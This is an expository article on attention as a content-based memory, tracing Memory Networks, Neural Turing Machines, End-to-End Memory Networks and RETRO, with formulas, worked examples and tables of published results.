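# Attention as content-based memory access: Memory Networks, RETRO and the debate over memory and context

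## What attention computes, and what is meant by memory and context

Attention lets a neural network combine information from many places in its input, giving some places more weight than others. It is the main component of the transformer, the architecture that underlies today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Attention compares one vector, the query, with a set of other vectors, the keys. Each key is paired with a value, and the result is an average of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

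Attention closely resembles reading from a memory. It takes a cue and returns the contents of the entries that match it. Computer scientists call this content-based addressing, because stored items are found by their similarity to a cue rather than by their location. Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance goes, and their answer affects what they build. If attention is already a memory, a model that overlooks or forgets things needs more text within reach of its attention or a better index to that text; otherwise, it needs another component.

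*MSA* (2026), short for Memory Sparse Attention, keeps attention as the memory and lets it search up to 100 million word fragments. Its performance falls by less than 9% as the length grows from 16,000 fragments to 100 million. By contrast, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that transformers "lack a native primitive for knowledge lookup" and have to imitate it with layers of computation. They therefore add Engram, a large table of vectors in which the model looks up entries directly, using the last few word fragments. Their 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a model without it that had the same size and used the same amount of computation, by 3.4 points on a test of knowledge (MMLU) and 5 points on a test of reasoning (BBH). The two designs are not quite rivals, because Engram stores fixed patterns learned in training, while MSA stores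 documents that arrive later.

### From text to queries, keys and values

A language model works on tokens, which are usually fragments of words, though common words often stay whole. The model has a table with one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for looking up a token's embedding. The embeddings of the input tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's output.

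Attention uses weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the vectors the network computes from a particular input, so they vary between inputs. Both can carry information, and people have called both memory.

An embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets the same vector next to "river" as next to "deposit". Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, compares that vector to a dictionary entry listing every sense of the word. Attention uses the surrounding tokens to determine which sense applies. For each token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this position, the key represents the kind of information this token can supply, and the value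 is the information itself.

For a single query the formula is:

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, a row of d numbers. Each row of the matrix K is a key, also d numbers long, and the rows of the matrix V are the matching values in the same order. The raised T means K is transposed, so q Kᵀ is a list of dot products, one for each key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is large when they point the same way. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V gives the weighted average of the values.

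The scores are divided by √d to help training. If the entries of q and of a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients of softmax, which training relies on, extremely small. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

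A layer runs several such operations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own weight matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. A single average blurs together whatever it draws on, and Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this loss of resolution.

The formula's output also does not depend on word order, since reordering the rows of K and V in the same way leaves it unchanged. To include order, the original transformer adds a vector that depends on the token's position to each embedding. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With either method, the match between a query and a key depends on the tokens' positions as well as their content.

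### Self-attention, cross-attention and the key-value cache

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The original transformer used both. Its encoder processed the sentence to translate, and its decoder produced the translation token by token, using self-attention over its own output so far and cross-attention over the encoder's output. Vaswani and colleagues already called the vectors from the encoder the "memory keys and values" in the paper that introduced the transformer.

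Halverson notes that most current language models are decoder-only. They use a single stack, with no separate encoder, to predict each token from the ones before it. A mask excludes later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

When a model generates text one token at a time, the key-value cache saves it from recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) derives from the formula that, to produce the next token, a head needs only the newest token's query but the keys and values of every token so far. The old keys and values never change, because the mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the software stores them in the cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt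 in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the token's query with every key in the cache.

The cache therefore grows with the text, and it gets big. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work out the size for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. It has 34 layers, each with four sets of keys and values, 256 numbers to a vector and two bytes to a number, which comes to 136 kilobytes per token. At that rate 100,000 tokens would fill about 14 gigabytes. (Most of this model's layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so its real cache can stay smaller.)

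The cache is large, but the model can recompute all of it from the text, so deleting the cache loses no information, though rebuilding it takes time. Each layer computes keys and values from its activations using fixed weights, and the text determines those activations. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the outputs matched token for token.

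"Context" means the tokens a model can attend to in its current pass. Under Phuong and Hutter's definitions, these are the current token and all the tokens before it in masked self-attention, and the tokens of the second sequence in cross-attention. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts it at up to a million tokens for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The model's own output counts towards this limit, as do instructions and search results that the user may never see. A file on a disk or a record in a database becomes context only when a program copies it into the window.

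### Five questions for comparing systems

Existing overviews cut the subject up in different ways. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, sort designs by what they store, when and how they update it, and how long it persists. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemOnce*, separate the writing, indexing and reading of a memory. Putting these together, and adding a question about training, gives five things to ask of any system:

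1. What does it store?
2. What writes the stored item?
3. How does the system address the item?
4. Do training signals pass through the choice of item?
5. How long does the item last?

The fourth matters for training, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the model's error and adjusts the weights accordingly. If a system picks only the item with the highest score, a small change in the scores usually leaves the same item on top, so the error stays the same and training gets no signal for improving the choice. A read that varies smoothly with the scores avoids this problem and is usually called differentiable lookup.

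We first apply the questions to the ordinary transformer, a decoder-only model in which every layer attends to the whole context. We start with this design because several current models are modified versions of it. Nie and colleagues list Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6, which alternate attention with layers that handle history more efficiently, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Next, which attend only to the most relevant tokens.

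An ordinary transformer stores key and value vectors, rather than text, for each token at each layer. Above the first layer, these vectors include information from earlier tokens, so they represent each token as it occurs in the passage.

The forward pass writes an entry to the key-value cache for every token, using weights fixed by training. No step selects which tokens are worth keeping or revises an entry later. For this reason, Zhoubian and colleagues class the cache as "implicit" memory, a by-product of computation without its own read and write controls.

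Attention finds an item by matching a query against keys, and position also affects the match. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares the keys to the index of a book and the values to its text. Because the two are separate, keys can be suited to finding an item and values to storing its content. The paper reserves the term "content addressability" for stricter cases such as the Hopfield network, an older memory model in which the cue is compared directly with the stored content. Attention is content-based in a looser sense, since the query is compared with a key computed from the same activations as the value.

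Attention can use position and still be content-based in the looser sense. In their 2014 work on the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory it can read and write, Alex Graves and colleagues pointed out that addressing by content is more general than addressing by location, because an item's content can include its location. Positional encodings rely on this. In the same passage, which Fleuret reproduces in *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*, they also report that some forms of generalisation in their experiments still needed addressing by location as a separate operation.

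Training signals can pass through attention's choice of what to read. Softmax gives every token in the context a weight above zero, and the weights vary smoothly with the scores, so training can use an error in the output to adjust the matrices that produced the queries, keys and values. Gershman and colleagues give a second reason not to select only the highest-scoring item, which is that this rule would be ideal without noise, but with noise a small disturbance can retrieve the wrong item altogether. The drawback of smooth weighting is that each read involves the whole context, and whether such an average counts as lookup is a separate dispute.

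A cache entry usually lasts until the model has finished responding. A chatbot seems to remember the previous turn because the application sends the whole conversation again each time. Providers keep some caches between requests to save work. OpenAI's documentation gives a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes by default for its newer models, or 12 hours at a higher price. A later request can reuse the saved entries only if it begins with exactly the same tokens, so the cache speeds up processing of text already in the request but adds no new information.

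### Several senses of "memory"

These answers don't settle whether the thing should be called a memory, and sources use the term differently. Zhoubian and colleagues call the term ambiguous and choose a meaning that includes the key-value cache but excludes the weights from pretraining and external databases. Anthropic's tutorial does almost the opposite, applying "memory" to the weights ("parametric memory") and to notes that a model writes in one conversation and that are inserted into the next ("written memory"), but not to context. Yet Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, describes the context window as a "working memory". Nie and colleagues define a memory state more broadly still, as any reusable state that means the model doesn't have to process its raw history again.

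Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word "memory" means. Two researchers can agree on all five answers for the transformer and still disagree about whether it has a memory, because one requires information to outlast the conversation and the other requires only that a cue can retrieve it. Experiments will not resolve that disagreement, but they can show whether trained models use attention to retrieve information, and how well a model performs when the only available remedy is to give it more context.

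## Attention as differentiable lookup: Memory Networks and their successors

The comparison between attention and memory is older than the transformer. Within about two months in 2014, three groups published networks that read from a store of vectors or sentences. Most networks for text were then recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one step at a time and carried everything forward in a fixed-size vector. In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argued that such a memory is too small and too compressed to hold individual facts accurately. Recurrent networks had trouble even repeating a sequence they had just read. Weston and colleagues proposed keeping each fact in its own slot and training a network to find the relevant ones.

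### Memory Networks

A memory network consists of an array of slots and four components:

- **I** (input) converts incoming text into an internal representation.
- **G** (generalization) updates the memory.
- **O** (output) reads the memory and finds the entries that bear on the question.
- **R** (response) turns what O found into an answer.

G could in principle compress old entries or overwrite useless ones. In the version that Weston and colleagues built, it only puts each new sentence into the next empty slot. Most of the work falls to O, which scores every stored sentence mᵢ against the question x and keeps the best one:

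o₁ = argmaxᵢ s(x, mᵢ)

"Argmax" means the i with the highest score. To compute s, the network adds up learned vectors for the words of the question, does the same for the stored sentence, and takes the dot product of the two sums. O then searches a second time, using the question and the first sentence together as the cue:

o₂ = argmaxᵢ s([x, m at o₁], mᵢ)

Finally, R scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and outputs the winner.

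In one of the paper's stories, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. The question is where the milk is now. The first search finds "Joe left the milk". With that sentence added to the cue, the second search finds "Joe travelled to the office", and R answers "office". A single search would be unlikely to find the second sentence, which doesn't mention milk.

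Weston and colleagues generated such stories with a small simulator that had four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest questions, a network with two searches was right 99.9% of the time, and one with a single search was right 44.4% of the time. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information better, was right 29.0% of the time. The comparison with the LSTM is uneven, though, because only the memory networks were trained with labels marking the relevant sentences.

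They needed those labels because the argmax, like any choice of only the top item, gives training no signal for improving the search. Weston and colleagues therefore trained the search directly. For each question they compared the correct supporting sentence with wrong ones, and the penalty for each comparison was

max(0, γ − s(x, correct) + s(x, wrong))

The penalty is zero once the correct sentence outscores the wrong one by a margin γ. This works well, but it requires labels showing which sentences are correct. A simulator can generate these labels automatically, but ordinary question-answering datasets rarely include them. Weston and colleagues listed training without such labels as future work.

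### Neural Turing Machines and the sharpness of a read

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, avoided the argmax by reading every slot at once, to different degrees. They called this a "blurry" read. In their system a neural network, the controller, produces a cue vector k, and a similarity function K compares it with each row M(i) of a memory matrix. The weight on row i is

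w(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

and the read returns Σᵢ w(i) M(i). K is cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The formula is a softmax with one addition, a positive number β that the controller also produces and that sets how sharply the read focuses.

The earlier example of three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0 also shows what β does. (Cosines never exceed 1, but softmax works the same way on any scores.) With β = 1, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With β = 5, the scores become 10, 5 and 0, and the weights become about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. If the items hold the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the soft read returns about 14.2 with β = 1 and about 10.07 with β = 5. A hard lookup would return exactly 10, which the soft read approaches as β grows.

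The training signal shrinks as β increases. A small change in the top item's score changes its weight p at a rate of βp(1 − p), which is about 0.22 for β = 1 and 0.03 for β = 5. By β = 20 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves practically no gradient to train on, as with the argmax. A soft read is useful because it can spread its weight over several items while the network is learning what to look for, and concentrate it later.

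After computing the content-based weights above, the machine can blend them with its weights from the previous step, shift the result by one or more slots, and then sharpen it. Sharpening is necessary because a shift can blur the weights. For example, a shift with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spreads a read focused on one slot over three. The controller also writes to memory, using the same kind of weights to erase part of a row and add new content, so training can shape what the machine stores as well as what it retrieves.

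In one experiment, the network used both ways of addressing together. Graves and colleagues presented a list of items, then repeated one and asked for the item that had followed it. After inspecting the memory, they concluded that the controller wrote a compressed summary after each item. To answer the query, it recomputed the summary, found the matching slot by content and moved one slot along. The version with a non-recurrent controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items after training on lists of at most six.

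### End-to-End Memory Networks

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam, Weston and Fergus, 2015) brought the soft read to Memory Networks. The model represents each stored sentence by two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for what the memory returns. It computes both from the same words using different matrices, and a third matrix turns the question into a vector u. The model then carries out three steps.

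1. p = Softmax(u·m). The model takes the dot product of u with every mᵢ and applies softmax to get the weights pᵢ.
2. o = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ. The read is the average of the c vectors under those weights.
3. u′ = u + o. The model adds what it read to the question.

These steps make up one "hop", and the next hop starts from u′ in place of u. The third step produces u′, which combines the question with the evidence so far, as the cue [x, m at o₁] did in the original network. After the last hop, a final matrix and another softmax turn u′ into a probability for each possible answer. Every operation is differentiable, so training can use errors in the answer to adjust all the matrices through all the hops, without labels for the supporting sentences.

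Sukhbaatar and colleagues published the attention weights for several stories, including one in which John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway. The question is where the milk is. On the first hop, the model put a weight of 0.88 on "John took the milk there" and 0.06 on an earlier sentence in which John drops it. On the second hop, "John took the milk there" had a weight of 1.00. On the third, "John moved to the hallway" had all the weight, and the model answered correctly. The dataset labels these two sentences as supporting facts, but the model was not trained on those labels. These are selected examples, but they show that a network can learn a soft lookup that is almost hard.

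### Results on the bAbI tasks

The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced. Each task is designed to test one skill, such as combining two or three facts, counting, negation or finding a path between rooms. A simulator like a text adventure game generates the stories from a vocabulary of about 150 words. Each task has 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and a model passes a task with 95% accuracy, a threshold Weston and colleagues called arbitrary.

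With 1,000 training problems per task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported these mean errors:

| Model | Labelled supporting facts in training | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Network, hard choice | yes | 6.7% |
| End-to-End Memory Network | no | 12.6% |
| Memory Network, hard choice with a rule of thumb | no | 40.2% |
| LSTM | no | 51.3% |

(For the end-to-end model, 12.6% is the figure in their text, while their detailed results have 12.4%.)

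The third row is the most informative comparison for the lookup view. It is a Memory Network that keeps the argmax but replaces the labels with a rule that the first sentence must share a word with the question, and the second must share a word with the first and with the answer. Given the same training data, the soft read made less than a third as many errors. The rule was crude, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

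The gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because the supervised model also had a more elaborate scoring function and could choose its number of hops. The end-to-end model sometimes failed badly after an unlucky initialization, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. With 10,000 problems per task and a larger end-to-end model, the gap narrowed to 3.2% against 4.2%.

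They also varied the number of hops, in a version of the model with slightly different training:

| Hops | Mean error, all tasks | Two supporting facts | Three supporting facts | Basic induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 47.4% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.6% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 3.5% |

Most of the gain on two-fact questions comes from the second hop, as one would expect if each hop fetches one fact. Basic induction needs a third hop. A typical problem states that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, then asks for Greg's colour, so the model must combine three sentences to answer "white". But the third hop did not improve results on questions with three supporting facts, so the number of hops is only a rough guide to how many facts a model can chain.

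bAbI is a small, artificial test, and it no longer separates good models from bad ones. *MEMO* (2020), a later memory architecture, solved all 20 tasks, as the best existing models already did.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested the model on ordinary text, storing the preceding words one to a slot and training it to predict the next word. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, its best perplexity was 111, against 115 for the best recurrent networks they compared it with. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. More hops helped here too, and with 100 words in memory, going from two hops to seven cut perplexity from 121 to 114. Some hops attended mainly to the most recent words, while others spread their attention over the whole memory.

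### Different text for the key and the value

In the end-to-end model, mᵢ and cᵢ are different vectors but represent the same sentence. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) let them represent different text. They reasoned that the key (mᵢ) should resemble the question and the value (cᵢ) should resemble the answer. For the question "What did Harrison Ford star in?", a useful key is a passage that mentions Harrison Ford, and a useful value is the title of the article it comes from, *Blade Runner*.

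Miller and colleagues tested the separation of keys from values on WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions about films. It raised accuracy from 78.5% to 93.9% when the facts came from a hand-made database, and from 69.9% to 76.2% when they came from Wikipedia articles. However, the researchers designed the key-value pairs by hand, and the version that returns titles only makes sense for documents whose title is likely to be an answer.

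### How the parts map onto a transformer

The transformer's other precursor came from machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the source sentence into one vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector, called an "annotation", for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their decoder scores all the annotations against its current state and takes a softmax-weighted average of them. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

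Bahdanau and colleagues also gave a reason to prefer averaging to making a single choice. To translate "the man" into French, a system must choose "le", "la", "les" or "l'" for "the", and the choice depends on the word that follows "the". Their model put weight on both "the" and "man" and correctly produced "l'homme". A system that had to match "the" with exactly one French word would not have used "man" to choose the article.

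The groups recognised the resemblance. Weston and colleagues described Bahdanau's model as a memory network whose memory goes back only one sentence, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues described their own as Bahdanau's model with several hops. The transformer's attention has the same parts:

| Part | Bahdanau and colleagues | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Vaswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | state of the decoder | vector u | query |
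| What the cue is compared with | annotation of a source word | vector mᵢ | key |
| What the read returns | average of the same annotations | average of the vectors cᵢ | average of the values |
| Score | small neural network | dot product | dot product divided by √d |
| Use of the result | input to the decoder's next state | added to u | added to the token's vector |
| Repetition | once per output word | once per hop | once per layer |

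The step u′ = u + o corresponds to a residual connection in a transformer, where each attention operation adds its output to its input vector and the next layer works from the sum. A stack of transformer layers therefore resembles a series of hops, except that each layer also has a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately after the attention step.

β has a counterpart as well. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the cue, which is why the Neural Turing Machine needs a separate number for sharpness. A transformer uses plain dot products, so a query five times as long gives scores five times as large, exactly as in the worked example. Training can sharpen a head's reads by making its queries or keys longer.

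Gershman and colleagues put these systems into one family. Each returns a weighted sum of stored values, Σ αₙvₙ. A similarity function compares the query with each key, and a "separation" function then exaggerates the differences to give the weights αₙ. Using softmax for separation gives attention, and using the maximum gives a hard lookup. With no separation, the read is Σ (q·kₙ)vₙ, which equals q multiplied by the single matrix Σ kₙᵀvₙ, so the system can add every new key-value pair to one matrix of fixed size. Softmax attention has to keep all the keys and values, as a memory with separate slots does.

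Recent papers state the view in much the same terms. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) describes attention as a differentiable key-value store in which each head is a distinct memory channel and the cache adds new entries during generation. He also suggests that keys can represent roles, such as the subject of a sentence, while values represent whatever fills them. He says this is only approximate in real models, because keys overlap, one head may serve several functions, and attention spread over many tokens blurs them together. *Cache What Lasts* (2025), which is about limiting cache size, defines the sequence of keys and values as the "in-context memory" of a language model.

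### What does not map

The first difficulty with a pure content lookup is that it ignores position. If a story puts Bill in the kitchen and later in the garden, both sentences match "Where is Bill?" equally well. In Weston and colleagues' simulation, adding information about sentence order raised the single-search network's accuracy on the hardest questions from 18.5% to 44.4%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a learned vector for each sentence's distance from the question and acknowledged that this allows "a kind of address-based access".

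The transformer's position vectors have the same effect. Vaswani and colleagues built them from sine and cosine waves so that, for any fixed k, the vector k places further on is the same linear function of the current one. They hoped this would make it easy for a head to learn to attend by relative position. A head that always reads the previous token uses the content-lookup formula to do what the Neural Turing Machine did with a shift.

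An End-to-End Memory Network performs one read per hop, while each layer of the original transformer performs eight in parallel, then concatenates the results and multiplies them by another matrix. The Neural Turing Machine is closer to the transformer in this respect because it can also use several heads in parallel. Graves and colleagues needed eight to get the best sorting performance from a non-recurrent controller.

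In a transformer, the store also changes between reads, because every token has its own query and updates its own vector, and the second layer computes its keys and values from those updated vectors. The hops in an End-to-End Memory Network may use different matrices, but they always apply them to the original sentences, and each read updates only u. A second hop therefore searches the same memory with an updated query, while a second transformer layer searches a memory that has changed. Comparing layers to hops accurately describes how a single token's vector is updated, but it leaves out the changes to the entries that token attends to.

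Memory networks and transformers also differ in where the query comes from. In a bAbI problem, the question supplies the initial query, u. Ordinary text has no question, so when Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their model to predict words, they set the initial u to the same constant for every input. A transformer computes a query from each token, so it has to learn what information to look up as well as where to find it.

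Lastly, a transformer's store is its own input. The first Memory Networks didn't select what to write either, but they could hold facts that weren't in the question. Weston and colleagues, for example, loaded one with 14 million statements extracted from web pages. Some later systems kept a separate store and filled it by training. Product-key memories, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, split each query in two and compare each half with its own short list of C keys, so that pairs of keys can address C² slots. *Direct access attention* (2026) points out that the slots in such systems hold trained weights, and that no content moves between positions through them. Attention does move content between positions, but it can read only from the current context.

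A large external memory also brings back hard selection, because a soft read has to score every item. Scoring all 14 million statements was slow, so Weston and colleagues grouped words into 1,000 clusters and scored only statements with a word from the same cluster as a word in the question. This left about 177,000 candidates and made the search about 80 times faster, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Scoring only statements that shared a word with the question was about 1,000 times faster, but F1 fell to 0.63. Miller and colleagues also used shared words to pick a subset before applying softmax. In both systems, the training signal reaches the candidates' scores but not the step that selects the candidates. The End-to-End Memory Network had no selection step on bAbI, where it held at most 50 sentences, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues warned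 that smooth lookups might not scale well to larger memories.

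## RETRO: retrieved text inside the model's computation

Like Miller and colleagues' network, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) selects a few candidates from its store before it applies a soft read, but it builds on a transformer and its store is far larger. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave language models access to up to 1.75 trillion tokens of text and ran a new search after every 64 tokens.

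Borgeaud and colleagues argue that larger models predict text better because extra parameters provide more computation for each token and more room to memorise the training text. They wanted to add memory without adding much computation. An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters for every token, so storing facts in them adds computation even for tokens that don't need those facts. Looking up text in an external store takes less computation, and the store's owner can add or delete documents without retraining the model.

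### The store and the search

To build RETRO's store, a program cuts documents into chunks of 64 tokens and saves a key and a value for each chunk. The value is the raw text of the chunk, N, and its continuation, F, which is the next 64 tokens in the document. The key is a vector that represents N, computed by averaging the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produces for each token in N. BERT is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while RETRO is trained.

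RETRO stores one key per chunk, which takes much less space than one per token. An earlier system, kNN-LM, stored a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token and needed 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. RETRO's index for the same text takes 215 gigabytes, and the index for its full store takes 93 terabytes. With Wikipedia as the store, RETRO still did slightly better than kNN-LM on Wikitext103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 18.97, compared with 19.54 for kNN-LM and 22.96 for a transformer without retrieval.

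The model works on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which it divides into 32 chunks. For each chunk C, the search looks for the stored chunks N with the smallest distance

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

The search returns the k nearest chunks, called neighbours, together with their continuations. Borgeaud and colleagues used two neighbours in training. The search is approximate and takes about 10 milliseconds over the full store. This is fast enough for generating text but too slow for training, so they ran all the training searches beforehand. They could do this only because BERT was frozen; otherwise the nearest neighbours would have changed during training. They also excluded neighbours from the same document as the training sequence, because the search might otherwise return the text the model had to predict.

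### From one chunk to the next

One of the paper's examples is the Wikipedia article on *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel by Maggie Shipstead. Editors added or heavily revised this article after Borgeaud and colleagues had collected the text in their store. The third chunk, tokens 129 to 192, is about the book's reception. It mentions a "Rave" rating on a review site and breaks off in a sentence about the *New York Times* best-seller list. RETRO uses this chunk to help predict the next one, in four steps.

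1. **Search.** BERT turns the third chunk into a vector, and the search returns two passages about the reception of other books. Both mention the same review site and the same newspaper's lists, and both go on to what *Publishers Weekly* thought.
2. **Encoding.** A small transformer with two layers, the encoder, processes each passage separately. It also has cross-attention to the main model's activations for the third chunk, so its output depends on the article as well as on the passage. With two passages of 128 tokens each, the result is a set of 256 vectors, E.
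3. **Reading.** At some layers of the main model, each token computes a query from its current vector h and compares it with keys computed from E. In the notation used earlier, the read is attention(hW₁, EW₂, EW₃), where the W's are trained matrices, plus an adjustment for position.
4. **Prediction.** The model adds the result to the token's vector. In the fourth chunk, the article cites *Publishers Weekly*, and RETRO predicts that name much better than it does without the two passages.

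Borgeaud and colleagues call the reading step chunked cross-attention because each chunk attends only to the text retrieved for the previous chunk. Text retrieved for earlier chunks can still have an effect through ordinary self-attention, since it has already changed the vectors of earlier tokens.

RETRO makes the passages retrieved for each 64-token chunk available one token before the next chunk begins, because a transformer's output at one position predicts the token at the next. The third chunk ends at token 192, so its passages are available at positions 192 to 255, and the output at position 192 can use them to predict token 193, the first token of the fourth chunk. The output at position 191 can't use them because it predicts token 192, which was already used in the search, so the passages could reveal the answer. For the same reason, no retrieved passages are available for the first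 63 tokens of a sequence.

Chunked cross-attention occurs in every third layer, starting at layer 6, though the paper's list of settings gives layer 9 as the start for the two larger models. The exact choice seems to matter little. Borgeaud and colleagues tried variants of a model with 247 million parameters and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions (lower is better). The standard design scored 0.822 and a version with a single cross-attention layer in the middle scored 0.823, but a version with cross-attention at every layer did worse, at 0.860.

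The continuations matter more than the neighbours. Without retrieval the figure was 0.987. Neighbours alone gave 22% of the standard design's improvement, and continuations alone gave 56%. A likely reason is that a neighbour resembles text the model has already read, while its continuation may resemble what comes next. The position adjustment encourages this use by treating the neighbour and the chunk used to search as if they began at the same place, which lines up the continuation with the chunk to be predicted.

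### A search without gradients and a read with them

RETRO performs two lookups. The first is a search that selects a few chunks out of 28 billion. This selection is discrete, and the training signal does not reach it. The second is a read, which applies ordinary attention to vectors computed from those chunks, so training can adjust the encoder and all the matrices involved. Training can therefore improve how RETRO uses the retrieved chunks, but not which chunks it retrieves.

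Some systems do train the search, including REALM, a 2020 question-answering model that adjusts its search to improve its final predictions. But each change to the network that computes the keys makes the stored keys out of date, so REALM has to recompute them periodically. Borgeaud and colleagues judged that recomputing the keys severely limits the size of the store. REALM and its contemporaries searched on the order of a billion tokens, about a thousandth of RETRO's store.

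Unlike a key-value cache, the store also contains text, which a program writes before the model runs, and each entry stays until someone removes it. A model with access to its training documents can copy private information directly from them, but the owner of the store can delete a document so that the search no longer finds it.

### How this differs from pasting text into the prompt

The simpler way to use retrieved text is to put it in the prompt, usually before the question. The passage then becomes part of the context. This works with any language model and requires no new parts. REALM already worked in this way, and Borgeaud and colleagues distinguish RETRO from it on this point. (The description in *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, that RETRO "directly appends retrieved content to the prompt" is therefore wrong, although the survey also mentions the cross-attention.)

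In RETRO, retrieved text takes up no room in the context window. A full sequence of 2,048 tokens has 32 chunks, each with two retrieved passages of 128 tokens, for a total of 8,192 retrieved tokens. Adding these to the input would make it five times as long, and the computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the length. In RETRO, the computation needed to process retrieved text grows only in proportion to the amount of that text, because each chunk attends only to its own passages. RETRO can also retrieve new passages as the text changes subject, whereas a system that retrieves once from the prompt is limited to its initial results.

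However, RETRO processes the passages less thoroughly, because they go through two encoder layers instead of the whole model, and the main model reads them at only a third of its layers or fewer. This seemed to be enough for predicting ordinary text, since a six-layer encoder lowered bits per byte only from 0.822 to 0.821. Answering questions was harder. After further training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, the largest RETRO model got 45.5% right with retrieved passages, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without them and 51.4% for a system called Fusion-in-Decoder. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO was relying too little on its encoder.

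RETRO also needs training before it can use retrieved text, but this training can start from an existing transformer. In a procedure they called "RETRO-fitting", Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of trained transformers and trained only the encoder and the cross-attention. This used 3% as many sequences as the original training, and the resulting models performed almost as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

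### Results in 2021

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four pairs of models, with and without retrieval, and tested them on several collections of text. The results below are for C4, a large collection of web pages, and are measured in bits per byte.

| Parameters without retrieval | Parameters with retrieval | Plain transformer | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 172 million | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
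| 368 million | 425 million | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 billion | 7.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Retrieval reduced the figure by about 15% at every size. The RETRO model with 425 million parameters did slightly better than the plain transformer with 7 billion. With retrieval switched off, the RETRO models did no worse than models that never had it, so they had not become dependent on the store.

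The gain depended heavily on the size of the store. For the largest model, a store of 4 billion tokens brought no visible improvement over the plain transformer's 0.78. The figure fell to 0.75 with 180 billion tokens, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full store. The number of neighbours mattered less. The largest model improved from 0.67 with one neighbour to 0.65 with 40, but got worse with more than 40.

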